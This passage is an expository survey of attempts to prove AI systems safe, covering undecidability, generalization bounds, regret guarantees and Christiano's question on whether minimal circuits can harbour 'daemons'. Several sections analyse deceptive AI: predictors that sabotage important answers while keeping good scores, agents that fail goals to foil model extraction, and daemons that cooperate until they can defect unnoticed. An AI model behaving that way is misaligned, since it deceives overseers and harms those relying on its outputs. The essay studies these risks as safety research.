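Rice's theorem rules out a general test for safe behaviour, and some researchers conclude that very capable AI systems can't be proved safe. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that runs an arbitrary program and then calls HarmHumans(), an instruction that harms people. This is the same construction as the predictor that returns 0.95 once an arbitrary program finishes. It follows that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether running the program on that input will harm anyone. The paper then assumes that a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, could simulate any program on any input, and concludes that nobody can compute in general whether it is safe to let such a system act.

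Alfonseca and colleagues know that engineers verify restricted classes of programs, for instance in train scheduling, but argue that this approach can't help with superintelligence. In their view, a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change must use a language that can express any program, and must take the state of the world as its input.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects that designers don't have to deal with arbitrary programs. It points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. It accepts that the impossibility argument has more force against a machine that runs arbitrary programs as subroutines, but answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't do this, and that the problems people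 want solved aren't arbitrary either.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the undecidability result and cite Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) for a similar one, but still propose, as in their 2024 paper, to build every system from models and operations already proved acceptable. This amounts to proving every such system acceptable by induction on the number of operations, and there can be infinitely many such systems.

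This proof requires a property that the whole has whenever its parts do. Finishing in finite time is one, because a network with finitely many layers, each doing a fixed amount of computation, does a fixed amount in total. Averaging preserves the property of being between 0.1 and 0.9, but addition may not, since 0.6 + 0.6 is 1.2. Nobody has a list of operations that preserve harmlessness, which depends on what people and other programs do with an answer.

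The judge program that Melo and colleagues place after the network makes such a list unnecessary, but only if somebody can write a judge that captures what people want.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that loops cause a further problem. A language model that stops after a fixed number of words always finishes, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may not. A judge that approves single replies also can't guarantee what the agent will do with a series of them. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps.

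Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system to stop, which works for any program that can't tamper with the counter. They also suggest a utility function in which the penalty for running time eventually exceeds every possible reward. That guarantee is weaker because it holds only if the system really maximises this function, and a trained system may not pursue the goal its designers specified. Even a system that is certain to halt may do harm first. Melo and colleagues write that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned.

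The pessimistic argument has a gap too. Alfonseca and colleagues assume both that the machine can simulate any program and that its language contains HarmHumans(). The first assumption isn't enough without the second. An interpreter could run any program it receives but output only the program's final number, clipped to between 0.1 and 0.9. No algorithm can decide for every program whether this interpreter will finish, but any answer it returns will be within that range. A machine that can run every program can therefore still belong to a class whose outputs are provably limited, although such a limit is much weaker than a proof of harmlessness.

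Alfonseca and colleagues also note that even tiny programs are hard to analyse. When they wrote, about 40 Turing machines (simple abstract computers) with only five states were unresolved, because nobody had proved that they run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof. The proof mostly used methods that each cover a whole family of machines, but about a dozen machines needed individual proofs. Undecidability didn't prevent this, since it rules out only a single method that works for machines of every size. Still, the exceptions show that even machines this small can lack the shared features that a general method relies on.

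### What a proof about a class cannot reach

A theorem about every member of a class can guarantee only the bounds that its worst member meets. For x between 0 and 1, the predictor 0.3 + 0.4x always outputs a value between 0.3 and 0.7. If the designer clips its output to between 0.1 and 0.9 and argues only from its membership in the class of networks clipped this way, the argument proves only the range 0.1 to 0.9, because other members reach those limits. A proof of the narrower range has to use this predictor's own coefficients, 0.3 and 0.4.

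For the same reason, these proofs can't establish honesty, since the classes of well-typed and non-stretching predictors, like the class of clipped networks, each include a predictor that answers 0.5 to every question.

Some facts about a predictor's contents may be less specific to that predictor than they look. The post *The Moonrise Problem* is named after an incident on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signals. *The Moonrise Problem* argues that proving the program correct wouldn't have helped, because engineers who forget the moon when writing the program will also forget it when writing the specification.

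The author instead imagines a system that learns to predict many kinds of real-world data and has an internal variable for whether a nuclear exchange has begun. The aim would be to prove that a wide range of systems that predict the same pattern must represent such a variable separately from everything else, and then to check that the system meets the theorem's assumptions. If this worked, a universal theorem could help establish what part of a network means. So far it is only a sketch, and the author isn't sure that the list of properties to prove is the right one.

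A single unsafe member also makes a universal theorem false, even if nobody would want to build it. In 2016, Nada Amin and Ross Tate published short Java programs that passed the type checker but could turn a value of any type into any other, such as a number into text. Java's run-time checks still caught the error. Most Java programs contain no such code and were as safe as before, but passing the type checker could no longer count as proof that a program was free of such errors.

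A designer faced with a counterexample can narrow the class to exclude it. The new theorem may be true, but the designer has to show that p meets the stricter condition, which may require inspecting details of p that the first proof had made irrelevant.

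## How the choice of class decides what can be proved

A designer can define a class by architecture (how its members compute their answers), by performance (how well they have predicted) or by training process. The choice affects both what a proof can establish about every member and whether any member is worth using. For example, nobody could use a predictor that answers 0.5 to every question to convey a misleading flood warning, but its answers would also be useless for predicting floods.

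The clip, the type checker and the rule against stretching distances all define classes by architecture. The clip is a loose condition that admits nearly every useful predictor, but also nearly every harmful one. A designer who fixes more of the architecture can prove more about the class, but excludes more useful predictors. At the extreme, the class contains only formulas like 0.3 + 0.4x, which are too simple to forecast the weather.

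A performance condition looks more promising, because it keeps the useful predictors by definition and the designer can check it by running tests.

### A perfect record on 1,000 cases

Suppose a predictor receives ten binary digits and answers yes or no. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and the designer has checked 1,000 of them without finding a mistake. Consider the class of all functions that answer those 1,000 inputs correctly. A member can answer each of the other 24 inputs either way, so the class has 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 members. On any given untested input, half the members are wrong. Exactly one member is right on all 24, and exactly one is wrong on all 24.

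Every member can be proved right on at least 1,000 of the 1,024 inputs, or 97.7 per cent. That may be enough if all mistakes are equally serious. But if one of the untested inputs describes an approaching flood, 8,388,608 members give the warning and the same number don't. The guarantee is also this high only because nearly every input was tested. With 20 binary digits there are 1,048,576 inputs, and 1,000 checks guarantee correct answers on only about 0.1 per cent of them.

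A trained predictor's chance of failing on the flood need not be even, because training doesn't pick a member at random. It often finds functions that continue the pattern in the data. But a proof about the whole class can't use that tendency, because on any given input half the members don't continue the pattern. The designer would have to write the tendency into the membership condition, for example by also requiring the predictor to be small, as Christiano's question does.

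### What random testing adds

The count above treats the 1,000 cases as a fixed list. Probability theory offers more if the designer draws the test cases at random from the same source as the questions that will come later. Call the share of n test cases that a predictor gets wrong its tested error, and its chance of being wrong on a new case its true error. Hoeffding's inequality states that, for one predictor fixed before the test, the chance that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

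ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n).

For n = 10,000, ε is about 0.014. A predictor that gets 3 per cent of the test cases wrong therefore has a true error between about 1.6 and 4.4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The inequality no longer applies if the designer uses the test results to choose the predictor. If 1,024 predictors each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all ten right, but its perfect score is no evidence that it will beat chance on new questions. Training also chooses a predictor by its results, from a vastly larger set, because it searches for weights that do well on the training data.

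Uniform convergence covers the whole class of predictors that the designer might have chosen. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the cases, no member's tested error differs from its true error by more than ε. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces uniform convergence to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971 and describes it as the earliest and most popular mathematical tool for proving that learning carries over to new cases.

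For a finite class the proof only has to add up probabilities. If each of N predictors has at most a chance q of getting a misleading test result, the chance that any of them gets one is at most Nq. There are 2ᵏ descriptions of k bits, so the designer replaces 0.05 with 0.05/2ᵏ and gets

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/0.05)) / 2n).

With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, ε is about 0.19, even though the class contains about 10³⁰¹ predictors. With k = 1,000,000, the formula gives 5.9. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. With 10,000 test cases, the bound becomes vacuous when k reaches about 29,000 bits, enough for roughly 1,800 16-bit weights.

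Even prompts can form too large a class. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the number of possible prompts can make such bounds vacuous when there are few examples. If the designer keeps a language model fixed and searches over prompts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, each prompt takes about 1,560 bits to describe. The formula then gives 0.23 for 10,000 test cases but 2.3, which is vacuous, for 100.

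Uniform convergence bounds the gap between tested and true error for every predictor in a class, but it doesn't imply that any of them is good. Even a class made up entirely of terrible predictors can satisfy it. In the three-line argument, the theorem would be that every predictor describable in 1,000 bits has a true error within 19 percentage points of its tested error. The designer still has to test p to get any reassurance about it. If p gets 2 per cent of the test cases wrong, its true error is at most about 21 per cent.

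A designer who can set aside 10,000 test cases until p is finished doesn't need the theorem about the class, because Hoeffding's bound for a single predictor gives 0.014 instead of 0.19. Uniform convergence is useful when the only cases available are those that guided the choice of p, or when researchers want to explain why learning works at all.

Both bounds also apply to the average error across questions. If one question in 10,000 is about a flood, a predictor that gets every flood question wrong and every other question right has a true error of 0.0001.

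### The class of predictors that training produces

Modern networks have far more than 1,800 weights, so researchers tried to shrink the class by leaving out functions that training would never produce. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, considered only the classifiers that gradient descent, the standard training method, outputs for a given source of data. This class, defined by the training process, can't be narrowed further without leaving out something that training might produce. In their examples, the classifiers have a tiny true error, but the bound still guarantees almost nothing.

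Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part, which reveals whether the label is +1 or −1, and a long noise part made of D random numbers, where D is much larger than the number of training examples. Training adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and uses the total as the weights. The classifier then behaves as follows:

- On a new input, the signal contributes 4 towards the right label. The noise contributes almost nothing, because random directions in a space of so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The classifier is almost always right.
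- On a training example, the example's own noise is part of the weights and contributes about 32 more towards the right label, which makes 36.
- If somebody reverses the noise in a training example but keeps its signal and label, the noise contributes about −32. The total is −28, so the classifier is wrong.

A data set in which all the noise is reversed is as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero. Every trained classifier therefore has an ordinary-looking data set on which its error is 100 per cent, although its true error is close to zero. Uniform convergence allows the designer to ignore a few unlucky data sets, but they must be the same ones for every classifier in the class, and here each classifier has a different one. The bound on the gap therefore can't be much below 1.

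Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its error on random test points fell as they added training data. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, even when it had been trained on about 60,000 points.

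The objection applies to a method of proof and doesn't show that these classifiers are unreliable. In the linear example, Nagarajan and Kolter use a formula for the trained weights to prove directly that the classifier will very probably have a small true error. So it is possible to prove a theorem about a training process that is simple enough to work out by hand. Nobody can do this for a large network trained on text, so Bengio and colleagues assume, rather than derive, a limit on how far training favours dangerous Predictors.

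Nagarajan and Kolter's result covers only two-sided bounds, and uniform convergence might still work if training explicitly penalises large weights. In their linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a simpler classifier with a small error and a non-vacuous bound. They stress that this bound wouldn't explain why the original classifier works.

### Non-empty bounds for large models

Much of the later progress came from simplified models of this kind. The designer fixes a code before seeing the data, and each predictor's bound then depends on the length of its description in that code. So even in an enormous class, predictors with short descriptions can have good bounds. But the bounds apply only to the compressed model. For example, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a bound for versions of the language model LLaMA2 with weights rounded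 to 2 bits may not hold for LLaMA2 itself.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) explain a further problem with language models in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. The formula needs independent cases, and neighbouring words aren't independent, so each case has to be a whole document. Models have hundreds of times more parameters than they have training documents, so a non-empty bound requires compressing the model more than 100-fold, which "cripples" its performance.

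Finzi and colleagues instead bound the error on each next token given the text before it. They tested this on the Pythia models but left out the largest, with 12 billion parameters, because it didn't compress properly. In a typical case they describe, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 7 (a geometric average) on its training text. The bound guarantees about 1 in 45, and random guessing would give 1 in 50,000. The guarantee is much better than chance, but it covers only single tokens in contexts from the training data, not whole answers that the model writes itself.

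Two papers from 2026 look for shorter or more natural descriptions. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, at 14.8 bits per token. This is only slightly better than the 15.6 bits of random guessing, and the measured loss is 7.4. The bound required a calibration set of size 200,000, and with 32,000 it is no better than random guessing.

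*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes a model as a record of its training. A student model generates batches of text, a stronger teacher accepts one, and the student trains on it. The code records only which batch the teacher accepted, which takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. Anyone with the same program and random seed can rebuild the student from this record. For models trained with the most efficient balance of size and data, the record takes about 1 bit per parameter. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for language models with billions of parameters, and their bounds become tighter as models grow. The class here contains every model that a fixed training program can rebuild from a short record, so membership depends on both the training process and the length of the record.

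Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come closest to giving a non-empty bound for a class that is defined by architecture and still contains useful members. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and train it further on questions whose answers a program can check. They fix the original model before looking at the training questions, so only their changes to it add to k. They first train a teacher by adjusting many values. They then train a student to imitate the teacher by adjusting very few values, and round each of these to one of five levels.

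The student's changes are on average about 15,000 times more compressible than the teacher's, yet the student keeps 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. This compression shrinks the gap in the simple formula above. With 450,000 questions, a 7,000-bit change gives a gap of about 0.07, whereas describing 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each would give a gap of more than 100. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 per cent above the original model's.

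Zhu and colleagues note that the guarantee fails if later questions come from a different source, unless labelled examples from that source are available. They also haven't shown that such small changes suffice for the much larger models in common use. Proving safety is also difficult because the class includes the original model unchanged, so a proof that every member is free of daemons would have to show that the original model is free of them.

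### Guarantees for any sequence of questions

Unlike all the bounds so far, online guarantees don't assume that new questions resemble the old ones. Suppose one of 1,024 rules for answering yes-or-no questions is always right, but nobody knows which. A predictor can take a majority vote among the rules that haven't yet made a mistake. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules are wrong and drop out, so the predictor makes at most ten mistakes. This holds for any sequence of questions, even one an adversary chose.

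Even if no rule is always right, a predictor can do nearly as well as the best of N rules. Each rule assigns probabilities to events, and the predictor forecasts with a weighted average of these probabilities, starting from equal weights. After each event, it multiplies each rule's weight by the probability that rule gave to what happened. The probability the predictor assigns to a whole sequence is then the average of the probabilities the N rules assign to it, which is at least 1/N of the best rule's. If a forecast's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, the predictor's total loss is at most log₂ N bits more than the best rule's. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules the bound is 1,000 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per forecast over a million forecasts.

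The excess over the best rule is called regret. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano proposes guarantees of low regret as a precise meaning for "this AI predicts well". The designer picks a comparison class, such as every strategy a living human could carry out, and assumes that the predictor's total score is close to that of the best member. Christiano prefers this to assuming a fixed source of questions, because the questions a system gets in use usually differ from those in training.

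Predictors can achieve low regret more easily than systems that act. After each event, a predictor can check how well every rule would have predicted it. A system that acts may see only the result of the action it took, so it may have to try each of N strategies in turn, and its regret can grow in proportion to N instead of log N.

An online guarantee limits the total loss but not when the losses occur. The majority vote above could make all ten of its mistakes on the ten questions that matter most. A predictor allowed a total loss of 1,000 bits could, on 100 occasions, assign a probability of only about 1 in 1,000 to a disaster that then happens.

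Christiano describes a worse case, in which the predictor is much better than humans at some trivial detail. Suppose it answers 1,000 trivial questions correctly, while the best human can only guess and gets 500 wrong. It then deliberately gets ten questions about evacuations wrong, while the human gets all ten right. The predictor has made 10 mistakes and the human 500, so the predictor still counts as better than any human. Christiano speaks of the predictor earning a "point" for each trivial success and using one up whenever people need an important answer.

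Christiano's remedy is to add simple modifications of the predictor itself to the comparison class. One of them uses the predictor for trivial questions and human judgement for important ones, and it makes no mistakes in the example. The predictor would have to match this combination, which reveals the sabotage, but only if the regret allowance is below ten mistakes. Christiano calls the approach "unsatisfying". It also makes the condition harder to check, since the comparison class now changes with the predictor.

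Online guarantees also depend on feedback, and for many important questions nobody knows the right answer. A predictor trained on questions that people can answer may learn to give the answer people would give, and it would score the same as if it had learned the truth. Online guarantees may also compare predictors on a fixed sequence of events. A self-fulfilling forecast, as in the hospital examples, then scores well, while a rival forecast that would have led to treatment and survival scores badly. The Arbital essay distinguishes this kind of guarantee from one that accounts for how an answer affects its own score.

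The best possible guarantee can also be hard to compute. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply mistake bounds to language models that should answer restricted requests safely. The smallest number of mistakes that any learner can guarantee for a class is its Littlestone dimension. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor, even from a full table of the class. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the safety of such a model can be unpredictable for both its developers and attackers. This difficulty applies only to finding the best bound. For any finite class, counting the N members still gives a valid bound of log₂ N mistakes, like the ten above, although it may be much too high.

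For networks trained in the usual way, it isn't clear what the comparison class should be. A reply to *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claims that any reasonable learning algorithm, including those that train deep networks to act, has vanishing regret relative to some natural prior (a weighting of possible environments). But the reply also says nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for deep networks.

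### What every capable agent must contain

A performance condition can also imply something about what a system contains. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that every agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals contains a world model. This means that the approximate probability of each next state, given the current state and action, can be inferred from the agent's behaviour. The theorem holds regardless of the agent's architecture or training.

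The class consists of agents whose chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the workshop, then press the switch", or a choice between such sequences. The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. In a simplified version, the agent has to push a door 100 times and can aim for it to open either at most r times or more than r times. A capable agent aims for the more probable result. If it prefers "more than r" up to r = 69 and "at most r" from r = 70, we can infer that the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes.

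If the true probability of a transition is P, the estimate is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075. For P = 0.01 it is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself. This theorem therefore also fails to cover rare events, because an agent can meet the condition and still treat a 1 per cent risk as zero.

The condition on n is essential. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal concerning only the next step, but whose behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. However, agents that fall short of the condition may still contain a good model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals, yet the average error of the models extracted from them was low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

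The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes a finite world with fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world. The theorem adds less for a pure predictor, since a system that accurately predicts the results of actions is already a world model.

This theorem proves something similar to the hope in *The Moonrise Problem* that every system that predicts certain data must represent certain facts. It is weaker in one respect, because it extracts the model from the agent's choices and doesn't locate a variable inside the network. It also doesn't show that an agent is safe, since it applies equally to an agent that floods towns and one that protects them, both of which need to know how rivers behave. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract an agent's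 world model and use it to check plans, which would help most where the agent understands its surroundings better than the overseers do. But if an agent deliberately fails at some of the goals used for the extraction, it no longer meets the theorem's condition, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the extracted model.

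## The smallest circuit that predicts well

A daemon can perform very well, so a class defined only by performance will include daemons if any are possible. In *Open question*, Christiano adds a condition on size, asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting his own behaviour at some level of accuracy, can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that each take one or two binary digits and return one. Its size is the number of gates.

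In the three-line argument, C would contain the smallest circuits for prediction problems, and the theorem would be that none of them is a daemon. This would only exclude errors that serve a goal, so the circuits could still make other errors. In the earlier example, where 1,000 of 1,024 questions were checked, the smallest circuit gives whichever answers to the other 24 need the fewest gates, so it may well fail to predict a flood.

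### Why short programs may hide daemons

Christiano contrasts small circuits with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that runs every possible program and takes a weighted average of the predictions of those whose output matches the data so far. Each extra binary digit in a program halves its weight, but running time doesn't affect the weight, so no real computer could carry out the method.

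Solomonoff induction makes few mistakes in total. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites the standard result that, on any binary sequence a program can generate, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest such program. But like the online guarantees above, this bound does not limit when the mistakes occur.

Christiano is "pretty convinced" that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, which he traces to "too much compute". Mark Xu works out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Suppose we want to predict what a person will type. One program could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and pick out the keyboard. It would take far longer to run, but its code might be shorter, because the universe may have had a simpler starting point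 than the room. A third could simulate a different and simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If the third program is the shortest, those inhabitants control part of the forecast. They could predict the typing correctly until somebody uses the forecast for an important decision, and then change the forecast.

Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with goal-directed inhabitants. Describing the situation where someone relies on the forecast would take at least a million bytes, so specifying the inhabitants' universe would add little to the total description length. These numbers are very rough, and Xu also discusses reasons the inhabitants might not try to influence the forecast, such as the resources needed to simulate other universes.

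Xu argues that a program can predict well and later turn harmful without anyone writing the switch into it. This is a reply to the objection that the switch would make the program longer than one that just predicts well. The program only specifies a universe, and its inhabitants work out for themselves that predicting well now and deviating later is to their advantage. Solomonoff induction ignores the time their reasoning takes.

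A circuit needs extra gates to do this reasoning. A short program can repeat one instruction a trillion times, but a circuit has no loops, so it needs separate gates for each repetition. Christiano suspects that the fastest way to solve any particular problem doesn't involve daemons.

### Removing the decision to cooperate

Suppose a daemon reasons about whether to predict well and concludes that it should. Christiano suggests that a smaller circuit could have this conclusion built in and skip the reasoning. That circuit would solve the problem equally well, so the daemon was not the smallest circuit that could. The smaller circuit could also never decide to stop cooperating.

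This is easy to prove for a tidy daemon. Let one part of the circuit compute a digit c, which is 1 if the daemon decides to cooperate. Let other parts compute an honest answer g and a harmful answer b. The circuit returns

(c AND g) OR ((NOT c) AND b).

On every scored question c is 1, so the output is g. We can therefore delete everything except the part that computes g without changing the score. If the honest part has 900 gates, the decision 200 and the harmful part 100, this reduces the circuit from 1,204 gates to 900.

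The same reasoning proves that no gate in any smallest circuit has the same output on all scored questions. If one did, we could replace it with a constant and get a smaller circuit. A smallest circuit therefore can't have a gate that signals "cooperate" on every scored question.

But a daemon could spread the decision over several gates. Suppose it cooperates whenever an odd number of three gates r, s and t output 1. All three can vary from question to question while the number of 1s stays odd. A smaller circuit may still exist, because r and s determine t on the scored questions. If t comes after r and s in the circuit, we can compute it from them with four gates and drop the gates that computed it before. A general proof would have to handle every such relation among any number of gates.

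Christiano's second version of the intuition is that a daemon that predicts well must do the predicting somewhere inside itself, so a circuit that does only the predicting should be smaller. Jessica Taylor explores a related idea in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, where an agent that wants a rocket that can reach Neptune simulates an alien civilisation and asks it for a design. The design might secretly serve the aliens. But if the agent can learn everything the aliens know, it can ignore their advice and choose the best honest design itself.

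Taylor also describes a case where this fails. A rocket works only if a hash function, which scrambles its input and is hard to reverse, turns the rocket's description into a string that starts with 100 zeros. The aliens know two designs that pass this test, one honest and one treacherous. The agent knows neither and would need about 2¹⁰⁰ random guesses to find a design that passes. The aliens send the treacherous design, and the agent accepts it because it would rather have a treacherous rocket than none.

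Christiano considers the question about circuits an easier version of this problem. The smallest circuit that predicts well must be at least as small as every other circuit that does, including ones nobody knows how to find. One of those other circuits has the honest design built in and works without aliens.

### A smaller circuit that nobody can construct

Christiano concludes that no efficient constructive argument can prove the theorem, which excludes most of the obvious strategies. The natural proof would describe a procedure that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. But if the daemon is cryptographically obfuscated, no efficient procedure can find the part to remove.

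A commenter replied that the smaller circuit only has to exist. Obfuscation makes circuits larger, so an obfuscated daemon has a smaller original. If a proof covers all the originals, the obfuscated versions can't be smallest either. The response was that this is a good reason to believe the statement but doesn't prove it. Another daemon might be just as tangled without ever having been obfuscated, and then there is no original to compare it with.

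Mathematicians often prove that something exists without constructing it. For example, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that answer yes or no to every question written as ten binary digits, but fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰ circuits with at most 50 gates. Nearly all these functions therefore need more than 50 gates, but the count doesn't identify any of them.

That count shows that many functions need large circuits, whereas the theorem about daemons requires small ones to exist. Its proof would have to start from something all daemons share, however complicated they are, and show that some of their gates are unnecessary, though it wouldn't have to identify which ones. It could even use an impractically slow procedure, such as trying every smaller circuit in turn, if someone could prove in advance that the search would succeed. But nobody has the precise statement of what all daemons share that the proof would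 need.

### Problems that already contain an agent

Christiano regards defining a daemon as a more serious difficulty than obfuscation. A commenter on *Open question* considered saying that a circuit contains a daemon if it does more optimisation than its problem requires. Suppose the problem is to predict a powerful agent whose actions are replaced by random ones 5 per cent of the time. The smallest circuit that is accurate enough will compute what the agent would have done without the random actions, rather than memorise them, so it will pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the noisy agent does. Under the commenter's definition, this circuit would contain a daemon, although it is only a good predictor.

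Christiano answered that he didn't know what the theorem would say. He expects better concepts to emerge from work on the proof, and doesn't expect anyone to define daemons cleanly first and then prove that some circuit has none.

Other commenters offered counterexamples in which the problem itself involves an agent. In one, a circuit has to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. During the training games, the opponent imitates a different player who picks strategies whose best replies are easy to beat. The smallest circuit that predicts those games contains a model of this player. Anyone who follows its predictions wins the training games but loses the later ones.

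In another, the circuit must predict what Christiano would say after thinking for n steps, where n can be any number up to k. The obvious circuit chains together k copies of a one-step simulator and uses a selector to read the answer from the nth copy. A circuit that always reads the last copy is smaller because it needs no selector. Suppose the simulated Christiano decides not to change his answer after step n on any question that might be scored. Then the smaller circuit predicts equally well, but on other questions he can use the extra steps as he likes. Preferring the smaller circuit therefore removes the selector, which would have kept those steps from affecting the answer.

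Christiano responds that the theorem will have to assume a "generic" problem, which excludes problems with goal-directed behaviour built in. This rules out a lot, including his own example of a circuit that predicts his behaviour, since people are goal-directed. Forecasting river levels from rainfall might qualify as generic, but forecasting whether a town will evacuate probably wouldn't.

### Upstream and downstream daemons

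Wei Dai gave another counterexample, which doesn't depend on an unusual problem. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success but gave them simpler goals, such as eating tasty food and making friends, because working out every action from the goal of reproductive success would have taken too much computation. The smallest circuit that matches human reproductive success might have the same simpler goals, and it would keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer help it reproduce.

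This led Christiano to distinguish two kinds of daemon. Let X be what the designer selects for, such as accurate forecasts.

- An upstream daemon pursues something that leads to X in training. For example, a flood predictor might aim to agree with a particular river gauge. This produces accurate forecasts until the gauge breaks.
- A downstream daemon pursues something that X leads to. For example, a predictor might want to stay in use so that it can mislead the town later. It forecasts accurately because the designer would otherwise replace it.

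Christiano says his argument plausibly applies only to downstream daemons. A downstream daemon has to work out from its real goal that it should forecast well, and a smaller circuit can leave out this reasoning. An upstream daemon has no such reasoning to leave out, and its goal is itself a shortcut, so selecting for small circuits could even favour it.

Christiano thinks upstream daemons are much more likely than downstream ones but much easier to deal with, because designers can test a predictor in a wider range of situations and retrain it. Testing helps less against a downstream daemon, which looks for the first chance to defect unnoticed. He notes that people usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they grow more capable, and he isn't sure the two kinds can be cleanly distinguished.

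### Circuits that learn

In 2019 Evan Hubinger argued that even the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* By "deceptive" he means, roughly, that a system does well in training but produces harmful behaviour elsewhere, as a daemon would. He considers tasks in which a system acts and receives a score, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit whose average score is at least B works by learning. On each task it searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it.
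2. Assume that on one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into a single one, which begins by picking one of the original tasks at random, with equal chances, and then continues as that task.
4. A circuit's expected score on the combined task is its average score on the original ones. If it scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks, it scores 0.8 on the combination. The same circuits therefore reach B in both cases, and the same one is smallest.
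5. This circuit is deceptive whenever the combined task picks the bad original. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

A commenter observed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception or the fact that the circuit learns. It would work equally well for any other property that a circuit shows on some task in the set. Steps 3 to 5 only move the problem from a set of tasks to a single task, so the conclusion depends entirely on the two assumptions.

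Hubinger supports the first assumption by comparing a circuit that learns with a table of stored answers. The table is smaller when there are only a few problems, but it grows with every problem added, while the learning circuit can stay the same size. If each stored answer takes 10 gates and the learning circuit has a billion, the learning circuit is smaller once there are more than 100 million problems.

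The second assumption is plausible because the size condition applies only to the outer circuit. That circuit needs a compact way to search, but the policy it finds doesn't have to be small or fast. The most compact search might look for short programs, and Christiano and Xu expect daemons among short programs. Selecting for small circuits gives no assurance about what those circuits select, a problem Hubinger calls "forwarding the guarantee".

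One commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that the size condition is meant to remove unnecessary reasoning, so it should also remove the search and build in the policy that the search would have found. Hubinger replied with a counterexample, the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. There are so many of these functions that a circuit that descends step by step should be smaller than one that stores the answers. The objection is strong for a fixed job, such as forecasting one river, but much weaker for a predictor that has to learn about a new river from the records in each question, because nobody can build in an answer that depends on records the circuit hasn't received.

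Nobody has found a task that satisfies both assumptions, so the argument doesn't prove that a deceptive smallest circuit exists. But to prove the universal theorem, someone would have to show that no task satisfies both. Hubinger adds that his example doesn't apply directly to real machine learning systems.

The disagreement continued in 2022. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, whose author doesn't "fully buy the proof", distinguishes several things training might favour: short programs, fast programs and circuits with few gates. The distinction matters because a huge table of answers can be quick to consult but takes many gates to store. *Training trace priors and speed priors* notes that selecting for speed encourages such tables, but that the fastest search over models may be a search over simple programs, which are likely to be deceptive.

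*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* restricts the conjecture to tasks that don't require deception. This removes problems like the dishonest opponent but not Hubinger's. The survey also considers the claim that strong pressure for speed would "squeeze out" the extra thinking deception needs, and gives Hubinger's argument as the rebuttal.

### Christiano's later view

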